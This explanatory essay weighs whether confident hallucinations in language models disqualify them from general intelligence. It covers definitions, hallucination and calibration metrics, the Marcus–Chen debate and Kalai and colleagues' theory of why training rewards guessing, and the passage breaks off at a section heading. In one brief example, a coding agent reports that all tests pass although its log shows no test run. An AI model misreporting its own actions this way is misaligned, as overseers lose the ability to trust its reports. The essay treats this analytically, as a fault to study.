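# Does hallucination disqualify language models from general intelligence?

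## What do hallucination, calibration and general intelligence mean here?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. Asked for the birthday of an obscure person, a model may well give a date as confidently as it names the capital of France. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. Some take them as proof that the models lack something general intelligence requires. Others attribute them to a tendency to guess, which better training and access to sources can reduce, and point out that people misremember too. The two sides disagree partly because nearly every important term in the debate has more than one meaning.

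### How a model produces a sentence

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives passages from a very large corpus of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly computing the probabilities, picking a token and adding it to the text. It can now continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward the responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

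Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the consequence with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs because cats look alike, but no algorithm can learn to read an animal's birthday from its picture, because birthdays follow no pattern. Similarly, a language model gets spelling and the names of capital cities right because spelling follows rules and the capitals recur constantly in text. If a person's birthday appeared in only one obituary, or nowhere, the model has learned what a date looks like but has little or no information about which date is correct. It completes "was born on" by the same calculation whether or not it has learned the birthday, so it produces a date either way.

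*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Four faults with one name

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model that writes "I am not sure, but perhaps 1954" is not hallucinating, even if the date is wrong, because it has labelled its answer as a guess.

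Researchers do not use "hallucination" consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish confident error from admitted uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination" figure may therefore combine the two.

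Even in the strict sense, "hallucination" covers several faults. The simplest is stating a wrong fact about something that exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

Sometimes a model invents the thing it describes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. The paper counts both as fabrications. Invented court cases and journal articles belong in the same category.

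A model can also cite a real source for a claim the source does not support. Suppose a user supplies a company report showing a 3% rise in sales, and the model's summary attributes the rise to a new product. If the report doesn't mention a new product, the explanation is unsupported and the citation is misleading, even if the explanation is true. According to Kim and colleagues, early research on machine-written text used "hallucination" to mean this kind of unfaithfulness to a given source, and the wider use came later.

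The remaining fault is that a model falsely describes its own actions. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent replies that all the tests pass, but its log contains no test run.

Evidence about one of these faults does not necessarily apply to the others. A closed-book test, in which the model answers from what it learned in training, can expose wrong dates and invented funds. Detecting a misread report requires a test with retrieval, in which the model receives search results or documents to answer from. Detecting a false claim that tests were run requires checking the log.

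### Confabulation, guess, bullshit

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that in psychiatry it means a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, traces its use in AI to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on enlarging low-resolution pictures of faces, where software had to supply pixels that the original lacked. The metaphor is misleading for a chatbot because it suggests faulty perception, and a model that answers a question about a dissertation is not perceiving anything.

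One replacement they have proposed is "confabulation", a clinical term for false statements that patients make about their own past or present situation, usually after brain damage, with no intent to deceive. Something plausible fills a gap in the patient's memory, and the patient believes it. The psychiatrist G. E. Berrios called this "honest lying", a phrase that *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) applies to the behaviour of models. Applied to a model, "confabulation" implies that the model lacks some knowledge and generates an answer anyway. The word also doesn't suggest sensory experience, which *Confabulation* (2024) gives as one reason for its popularity.

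The comparison between language models and patients who confabulate has limits. Skywritings' *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), a blog dialogue that favours the term "confabulation", points out that patients have feelings about their stories. Clive Wearing, a gentle man with profound amnesia, could become violent when people confronted him with evidence against his account, whereas a chatbot apologises at once and tries another answer.

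Engineers have since given "confabulation" conflicting technical definitions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word for arbitrary answers that a model gives when it lacks the knowledge, and that may change each time someone repeats the question. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is reworded; if some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Kalai's three wrong birthdays could count as confabulation under either definition. A popular misconception that a model repeats word for word every time would count only under Kim's.

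Kalai and colleagues prefer to describe hallucination as guessing. A student who does not know an answer will write something down if the exam does not deduct marks for errors. The researchers argue that a model does much the same when developers judge it only by how many answers it gets right. Describing it this way attributes hallucination to incentives. It also tacitly assumes that the model's internal state carries some trace of its uncertainty, which a better incentive could bring out.

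"Bullshit" is also a technical term, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply it to ChatGPT. They distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, and they hold that the output of language models is at least soft bullshit. On this account, the cause is what the system is designed to do, and correct answers can be bullshit as well as errors. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post about their paper, reprints the passage in which Frankfurt allows that bullshit need not be false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index to measure indifference to truth and reports that training on human feedback makes the problem significantly worse. Training could presumably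 also reduce this indifference, which makes the charge milder than it sounds.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three mental metaphors: hallucination, confabulation and bullshit. Von Csefalvay would simply call the models wrong. One advantage of "hallucination" is that, through overuse, it now implies little about the cause of an error, so one can say that a model hallucinated without saying why.

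### Accuracy, abstention and the hallucination rate

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 10. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 60%. Its abstention rate, the share it declines to answer, is 10%.

The hallucination rate depends on who is counting. AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In the invented set that gives

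30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

The formula takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. (The real test also grades some answers as partly correct, and these count in the denominator.) In OpenAI's article, the denominator is all the questions, which gives the same model a rate of 30%. Both figures are valid, but they are not comparable.

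For example, one question on the test asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a reliable source, the reply counts as an abstention. The instructions tell the model beforehand that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

Suppose the invented model had abstained on 20 of the 30 questions it got wrong. Its hallucination rate would fall from 75% to 25%, but its accuracy would still be 60% and it would know no more than before. In real models, too, higher accuracy doesn't always come with a lower hallucination rate. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy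 of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate can also mislead, and it means little without the model's accuracy. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly has a rate of 100%, because it never abstained, while a useless model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. Likewise, if a model is calibrated, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true.

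Calibration is separate from accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 very hard questions, gets 20 right, and gives its confidence each time as 20%. It is inaccurate but well calibrated, and its user knows to check every answer. Another model gets 90 right but claims certainty on all 100. It is far more accurate but badly calibrated, because its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell the ten wrong answers from the right ones. OpenAI makes a similar point about a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

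In the invented set of 100 questions, the model attempted 90 and got two thirds of them right. It was calibrated if its confidence in each of those answers was about 67%, and overconfident if it was 95%. Its accuracy and its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate are the same in both cases, so neither number measures calibration.

Calibration alone is rather easy to achieve, though. The model that wrote "20%" beside every answer didn't help its user find the 20 correct ones. Users want high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, and a model can be calibrated overall without providing that.

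Calibration can describe either the confidence a model states in words or the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text as it writes. Kalai and colleagues' theory concerns the probabilities. Müller and colleagues add that good calibration inside the model does not by itself carry over to the answers users see. For that, the model needs some form of metacognition, which means monitoring its own knowledge and acting on the result, for example by checking a source or abstaining.

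### Disqualifier or shortfall?

General intelligence, called AGI when the system is artificial, is cognitive ability as broad and deep as a person's. Definitions differ on how much breadth and depth that requires, but few people expect perfection, since no person would meet that standard.

A deficit can count against a system's general intelligence as a disqualifier or as a shortfall. A disqualifier rules the system out by itself, however strong the system is elsewhere. For example, narrowness disqualifies a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else, and playing even better chess would not change that. A shortfall is a deficit of degree that lowers a system's standing a little without ruling it out, as when an otherwise capable person is very bad at remembering names.

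Hallucination could either disqualify language models from general intelligence or be a shortfall in reliability. If nothing in a model separates what it has learned from what it is making up, more training data would leave that defect in place and only reduce the number of questions on which it shows. The argument for disqualification would then be strong. But a model may represent this difference and still make things up because training rewarded it for answering regardless. In that case hallucination would be a shortfall, possibly a large one, and the remaining question would be how much reliability general intelligence requires.

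## Why do some researchers say confabulation rules out general intelligence, and what do others reply?

People who hold that hallucination disqualifies language models seldom set the argument out in steps. Most versions of it come down to these:

1. A generally intelligent system must be sensitive to truth. What it asserts has to depend, at least roughly, on what it has grounds to believe.
2. The confident confabulations of language models show that they lack this sensitivity.
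3. Therefore language models are not generally intelligent, however well they do elsewhere.

Few people in the debate deny that general intelligence requires sensitivity to the facts, since a system whose statements bore no relation to them could hardly plan a train journey. They disagree about whether confabulation shows that language models lack this sensitivity. A clock that runs ten minutes slow still follows the time, unlike a stopped clock, but one wrong reading isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers who think confabulation rules out general intelligence treat a language model as something like the stopped clock, so they need to explain why the models are right as often as they are.

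### One process for true and false statements

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues in *Humans versus Machines* that a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, which reconstructs the words that are likely in a given context. He says the models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood", have no reasoning process reliable enough to guarantee their inferences, and can't check their own work. On his account, hallucination results from how the models normally work, because the process that lets them go beyond their training text also causes them to make things up. Marcus thinks this process would produce some errors even if the training data were perfect.

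He also responds to the objection that people say false things too. People lie, misremember, speak without thinking, take drugs and suffer from mental disorders. A model has no intentions or financial interests, so he argues that its errors must have a different origin. He says the goal of AGI is a machine that can "reliably reason and plan about a wide swathe of the world", not a copy of humans, and nobody wants an AGI that lies or has a psychiatric disorder. If a machine can't reason and plan reliably, the fact that people also make mistakes doesn't fix that. He expects that a machine that can will need a different structure, in which "facts are first-class citizens".

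Marcus is right that a human fault doesn't excuse the same fault in a machine. But this point is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If AGI doesn't have to resemble people, it shouldn't matter that a model's errors arise differently from human ones. Only its reliability should matter, and reliability comes in degrees. Making some errors can't disqualify a system either, since every person makes some. Marcus's argument for disqualification therefore has to rest on the three missing abilities.

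The claim about checking is plausible for a model that answers closed-book in one pass, because it consults nothing, but less obvious for a product that can run a search or execute a program. The claim about reasoning has become harder to state. In 2026 Marcus co-signed an article, discussed below, which accepts that models have produced correct proofs for isolated open problems in mathematics but attributes this to rapid search and recombination of known techniques. Even if that is right, finding correct proofs this way involves some reasoning, so the objection has to be that models don't reason dependably or widely enough.

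The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that models can't distinguish truth from falsehood. Marcus supports this claim by saying that the same process produces both true and false statements. But the claim doesn't follow, because the process can be in different states for true and false statements.

Marcus could be right that a model produces facts and confabulations by the same process, and still be wrong that nothing in that process distinguishes them. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 98%. It then completes "was born on" for someone who hardly appears in its training data, and no date gets a probability above 1%. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the finished sentences look equally confident, but anyone who could see the probabilities would know which sentence to distrust.

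He could reply that a high probability only means that text often continues that way. If thousands of websites repeat a misconception, the model may give it 98% too, so the probabilities reflect familiarity rather than truth. This is a fair point, but people are in much the same position. Someone who has heard a myth since childhood feels sure of it. When people can't look something up, they have only a rough sense of whether they learned it or are making it up. If general intelligence requires no more than that at the moment of answering, the question is whether a model also represents this difference and can use it, and we can't answer that from how models generate text.

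### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater give a different reason for thinking that models lack sensitivity to truth. They argue that a language model's purpose is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, and that this purpose involves no concern for truth. They therefore call all of ChatGPT's output bullshit, including its correct answers.

Their argument counts a model's correct answers as bullshit too, so it would still apply if a developer halved the model's error rate or eliminated its errors. This makes the argument very hard to overturn, but it also means the argument doesn't depend on hallucination. Somebody who accepts it should object just as much to a model that never hallucinates.

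"Indifferent to truth" can also mean either that a system has no wish to get things right or that its output doesn't vary with the facts. A clock has no wish to get the time right, but its hands still follow the time. Hicks and colleagues make a good case that models have no wish to get things right. The argument for disqualification requires showing either that their output fails to track the truth or that nothing can be intelligent unless it cares about truth. The latter premise is about motives, and perhaps consciousness, more than cognitive ability. Their paper was about what to call ChatGPT's output, so anyone who draws a conclusion about AGI from it has to defend that further inference.

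Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a similar complaint about behaviour. Salvaggio denies that a model which passes the bar exam even behaves as if it knows the law, because practising law involves valuing truth and current systems don't behave as though they value it. Anyone who judges intelligence purely by what a system does would have to take this version seriously, since a lawyer who regularly cited invented cases would not seem to know the law, whatever her exam results. Salvaggio is much less concerned about programming, because code either runs or doesn't and human programmers make errors too. But developers can measure behaviour and try to change it, so this version of the complaint does not yet show that the fault is permanent.

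### Evidence from an experiment on news sources

The argument became a public dispute in February 2026, when *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that current models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour, joined Marcus in a letter to the journal, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer piece on Marcus's newsletter, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI, which used to demand robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks doesn't demonstrate such competence. As an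 example, they cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. A system that gives the right diagnosis without the evidence for it can't have reached it by weighing that evidence.

Their point about processes is the most relevant to confabulation. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces Capraro's summary, that the same behaviour "can come from totally different epistemic pipelines". The longer article gives the example of pigeons that Herrnstein and Loveland trained in 1964 to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Similarly, a model can give a correct answer without anything like judgement.

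They cite an experiment as evidence that it doesn't. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with expert ratings of news outlets and with people who were not experts. Quattrociocchi, who took part in the research, describes it in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. Fifty people and the six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings, and the researchers also told the models to state their criteria. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together, while people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience. Loru and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that results when surface plausibility replaces verification.

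An early preprint of the research illustrates judging by wording more clearly. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news sites' home pages and asked them to label each site reliable or unreliable, without defining "reliable". The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini labelled a third of those unreliable. When asked which words had been decisive, the models listed terms such as "deep state" and "natural cures" for the unreliable sites. They were also more likely to label a reliable site unreliable if it leaned to the right. But the researchers point out that a home page may not reveal an outlet's editorial standards or corrections policy. The models therefore had little except the wording to judge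 by.

The longer article by Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claims that when the evidence about a source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, whereas models issued confident verdicts even if the input said that the evidence was uncertain. This claim matters more for hallucination, because such a failure to abstain would be very close to confabulation. Neither of the two other accounts of the experiment repeats it. The abstract of the published paper says only that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors", and Quattrociocchi's article in *Scientific American* describes a difference in justifications without mentioning confidence. In the preprint, the models had to choose between two labels and could not withhold judgement. The finding about justifications is therefore better supported than the one about confidence.

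Neither finding would establish Quattrociocchi's strongest conclusion, stated in Scientific American, that a model can't know when it is hallucinating because it "cannot represent truth in the first place". The experiment compared models' and people's ratings and their written reasons for them. Written reasons are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, and not much better for people, who also give sincere but false explanations of their behaviour. To find out whether a model represents the difference between what it has learned and what it is inventing, researchers have to examine its internal states or test how well its confidence predicts its errors.

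Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the broader case that models and people come to know things in sharply different ways. Even if they are right, a different way is not necessarily an inferior one. The reply to *Nature* relies on Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. By that standard, a system qualifies if it achieves enough goals in enough environments, whatever happens inside it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus can argue that current models fall short of this standard, but they can't very well use it to show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

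Tim Maudlin has an argument for examining how a system produces its replies that doesn't depend on any definition. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, he asks readers to imagine an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. Process therefore matters, but it matters as much for accurate answers as for hallucinations, and the example doesn't show which processes are good enough.

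Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, argues that the process is already known in the case of models. He thinks the statistical prediction of tokens is enough to explain what they do, without adding understanding or intelligence, whereas no such alternative explanation is available for human behaviour. This argument seems to prove too much, because people wouldn't stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day gave a complete account of how neurons produce speech. "Token prediction" also describes what a model is trained to do and doesn't explain much about how it does it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says in an article by Johnson for the University of California that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

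### "Humans do it too"

Chen and colleagues instead start from the premise that humans are generally intelligent and ask what that shows about the standard. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, where breadth means competence in many domains and depth means strong performance within them. According to Johnson, they say it doesn't have to be perfect, cover every cognitive task, work the way human intelligence does, or exceed human ability. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, calls the demand for perfection a common misconception.

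They sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They think current models have reached the lower two tiers, and that this is more evidence than anyone needs to credit a stranger with general intelligence.

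Chen and colleagues write that hallucination is becoming less common and "does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", because people are prone to false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi quotes this reply in the discussion at Daily Nous.

Chen and colleagues point out that people also say false things. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a confident falsehood is disqualifying in itself, because by that rule no person would be generally intelligent. But Marcus takes the falsehoods as a symptom of missing abilities. The comparison with people doesn't show that models have those abilities, so it leaves open whether models are generally intelligent.

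Their comment also relies on accuracy more than this answer suggests. They answer the objection that models have no goals of their own by saying that the Oracle of Delphi had none either, and they describe the oracle as "a system that produces accurate answers only when queried". They answer the objection that models have no bodies by saying that people would consider an entity profoundly intelligent if it responded accurately to any question without ever moving. Both replies are persuasive partly because the answers are assumed to be accurate. An oracle that made up an answer whenever it lacked one, in the same tone as its other answers, would be a less persuasive example. Someone could still consider it intelligent, but the examples don't show how much inaccuracy is tolerable.

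Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and says that confabulations "are exactly what people do, we do it all the time", as transcribed by Marcus in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. He gives Marcus as an example, saying that Marcus doesn't understand how neural networks work and has made up an account in which they paste together text from the web. Hinton says networks store only numerical weights, not text.

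The example is poorly chosen. Marcus replies that he never thought networks literally store text and that "pastiche" was an analogy. Even if his theory were wrong, he could give reasons for it and be argued out of it, which makes it different from a made-up birthday. But the general claim doesn't depend on this example. How often people confabulate, and whether they do it the way models do, are questions for psychology.

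Marcus thinks language models' errors differ in kind from human ones. ChatGPT once stated, with no evidence, that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects that it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He writes that he has never met a person who made up something like that except as a joke. People forget where they put their car keys, but that is a different failure with a different cause. Freschi makes the same point against Chen and colleagues, arguing that a model can make mistakes no human would because it picks the wrong statistical correlate. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual framework for research on hallucination, also distinguishes human errors from AI errors, which it traces to several layers of technical weakness, starting with gaps and biases in the training data.

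Some people do invent things wholesale, however. David Duffy, another reader at Daily Nous, compares models with patients who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which confabulation is common. He doesn't think such deficits mean that a person lacks general intelligence. If he's right, a generally intelligent person can make even the kind of error that Marcus thinks healthy people don't make. Marcus could object that these patients keep many other abilities that models lack, but then the lack of those abilities, not the confabulation, would disqualify the models.

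So the fact that humans err too doesn't show that human and machine errors are of the same kind, and Hinton would need much more evidence to justify his "exactly". But a difference in kind wouldn't disqualify the models. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that intelligence need not follow the human pattern, and a mind with a different design would presumably make different errors.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps. Business Ghana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* (2025) reports him saying that AI's mistakes don't count against its intelligence, but conceding that the confidence with which models state falsehoods might be a problem. Confidence seems to be the right thing to judge. A wrong answer may reveal only a gap in knowledge, which everyone has, but giving it with complete assurance raises the suspicion that the system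 can't find its own gaps.

### Shameless guesses

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in April 2026 calling hallucinations shameless guesses instead. According to *Worth Reading* (2026), a short post on the ipSpace blog, his reason is that training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues give much the same reason.

The same post treats "shameless guess" and "bullshit" as synonyms, but they support opposite conclusions. A student who guesses in an exam wants the right answer and uses whatever she half remembers to get it, whereas a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether what he says is true. If a model's errors resemble the student's, they are weak evidence about its sensitivity to truth. They show that it lacked knowledge and had no incentive to say "I don't know". Scoring its answers differently might then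 change its behaviour without giving it any new ability.

Alexander's account has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. He says that training rewards guesses, but this doesn't establish whether a model resembles the student, who knows she is guessing, or a patient who confabulates and believes the story. In the discussion under his Astral Codex Ten post, he explains that an earlier draft offered a second explanation, a comparison with the neurological condition called Wernicke's. He removed it as a red herring because he couldn't see how training would encourage that kind of error.

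One of his readers notes that in pretraining a model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. It doesn't commit to an answer, so it isn't clear what penalising a guess would mean. The reader sees more promise in changing the rewards in post-training, so the comparison with exams probably fits only part of a model's training.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as knowing that one is guessing. A reader cites brain-imaging research in which true and false recollections produced different brain activity, even though people accepted both as true and couldn't report the difference. A model might likewise process fact and invention differently without being able to report it. If so, it would be misleading to say either that nothing in the model separates the two or that the model knows when it is making things up.

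### What would separate the two readings

The debate so far has relied heavily on anecdotes and descriptions of how models work, which are consistent with either view. Other kinds of evidence could settle the question, starting with evidence on whether a model has a usable signal of when it lacks the answer.

A Daily Nous commenter who signs as nikolasdi describes what such a signal looks like in a person. A philosophy professor who answers specific questions can say more or less where her answers are likely to be weak, and one could compare her warnings with her mistakes. The commenter claims that where a language model's answers will be weak is completely unpredictable. Researchers can test this claim by asking a model for its confidence, or by reading its probabilities and other internal states, and checking whether the result predicts which answers are wrong. The signal should work on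 new questions, not only on the ones researchers used to find it. If no such signal exists, the argument for disqualification is strong.

A signal that only researchers with access to the model's internals can read would refute the claim that nothing in the model registers the difference. But the model would still resemble the people in the brain scans. To count as metacognition, the signal has to affect what the model does.

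One way to find out is to change the incentives. The invented model from the previous section answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstained on 10. Suppose its developers start to penalise wrong answers, and it now abstains on another 30 questions. If it can identify its guesses perfectly, it drops the 30 wrong answers and keeps the 60 right ones. If it can't identify them at all, it drops right and wrong answers in the same proportion as it gave them, 20 right and 10 wrong, and is left with 40 right and 20 wrong.

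The number of wrong answers falls whether or not the model can recognise its guesses. The hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, also falls, from 75% to zero if the model can recognise them and to 33% if it can't (20 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly). A lower rate therefore doesn't prove that a model can recognise its guesses, because the rate also falls when a model simply answers fewer questions. The share of attempted answers that are right does distinguish the two cases. It starts at 67%, then rises to 100% for the model that can recognise its guesses and stays at 67% for the one that can't. Real models will presumably fall somewhere in between, and the further this share rises, the more hallucination looks like a shortfall that training can reduce.

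If healthy people also invent things when they know little and feel pressed to answer, and do so about as confidently, then this kind of confabulation can't by itself rule out general intelligence. If people distort what they have learned but almost never invent things outright, Hinton is wrong and the reply by Chen and colleagues is much weaker. Even then, the models wouldn't be disqualified, because Marcus would still have to show that they make their unfamiliar errors because they lack something every general intelligence needs. To show that, he would need the evidence on how well models detect their own ignorance.

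## Why does training produce confident falsehoods, and must it?

Marcus treats hallucination as a sign that language models lack certain abilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace it to how developers train and test the models. They argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that most tests then reward guessing. Other researchers have published proofs that no language model can stop hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues' argument or the proofs would support disqualification if they identified something that a general intelligence must be able to do and language models can't.

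### Recognising a valid statement

A base model, meaning a model after pretraining only, gives some probability to false sentences even when all its training text is true. It is trained to match the probabilities of text in general, including text it has never seen, so it has to spread some of its probability over new sentences, and some of those are false. A program could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by repeating random passages from an error-free corpus, but it wouldn't match the probabilities of text in general.

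To work out how many, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. The model sees a statement and has to say whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are a random selection from all plausible errors. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It answers "valid" if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Its mistakes on the test then set a minimum for its mistakes in writing:

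err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test statements that it classifies wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors.
- δ concerns the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model generates such statements and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

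A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If δ is zero and a model misclassifies 20% of the birthday statements in the test, at least 39% of the birthday statements it generates are wrong.

The inequality holds because both ways of failing the test lead to errors in writing. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all the errors as valid. It gives each one a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Now suppose it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training source. If δ is zero, a tenth of the model's own output also consists of statements at or below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid statements are so few that they can fill only a small part of that tenth, at most |V|/|E| of all output, and errors fill the rest. The inequality has a factor of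 2 because errors and valid statements each make up only half of the test.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model in whatever direction improves its predictions of the text. If the model generated its high-probability statements less often than they occur in the source, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve those predictions.

This argument doesn't depend on the type of neural network or on producing one word at a time, which Kalai and colleagues point out people do too. The differently structured machine Marcus hopes for would make the same kind of error if developers fitted it to text in the same way and stopped there.

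A model can fail the Is-It-Valid test for several reasons, and only some are limitations of the model. Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the newer DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Models read that word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, correctly finds one D. A better model can avoid such limitations, but no amount of intelligence reveals a birthday that the text doesn't contain.

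### Birthdays that appear once

The theory estimates how many such facts are missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once, called singletons. Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Ana's birthday, three give Ben's, and one each gives Dora's, Emil's and Farah's. Three of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 30%.

Those three dates indicate how much the text has left out, though the model may remember the dates themselves correctly. A birdwatcher who saw many species only once this morning should expect new ones this afternoon. If she had seen every species a dozen times, she would probably have seen nearly all there are. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, in which the chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen only once.

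About 30% of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore concern people who don't appear in the ten. A base model imitates the source, so about 30% of the birthdays it gives are also for such people. Each of those dates has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so nearly all of them are wrong.

Ten statements are far too few for the theorem that Kalai and colleagues prove, so this set only illustrates the idea. The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

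err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. The term with N is larger than 1 until N reaches about 8,000, so the formula gives no minimum for smaller training sets. With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. The researchers also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, which is close to the minimum.

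Someone who had read only those ten statements wouldn't know anyone else's birthday either, and nobody would think her less intelligent for it. But she would probably say she didn't know. A base model rarely generates that answer, because its training text contains few examples of people writing about birthdays they don't know.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

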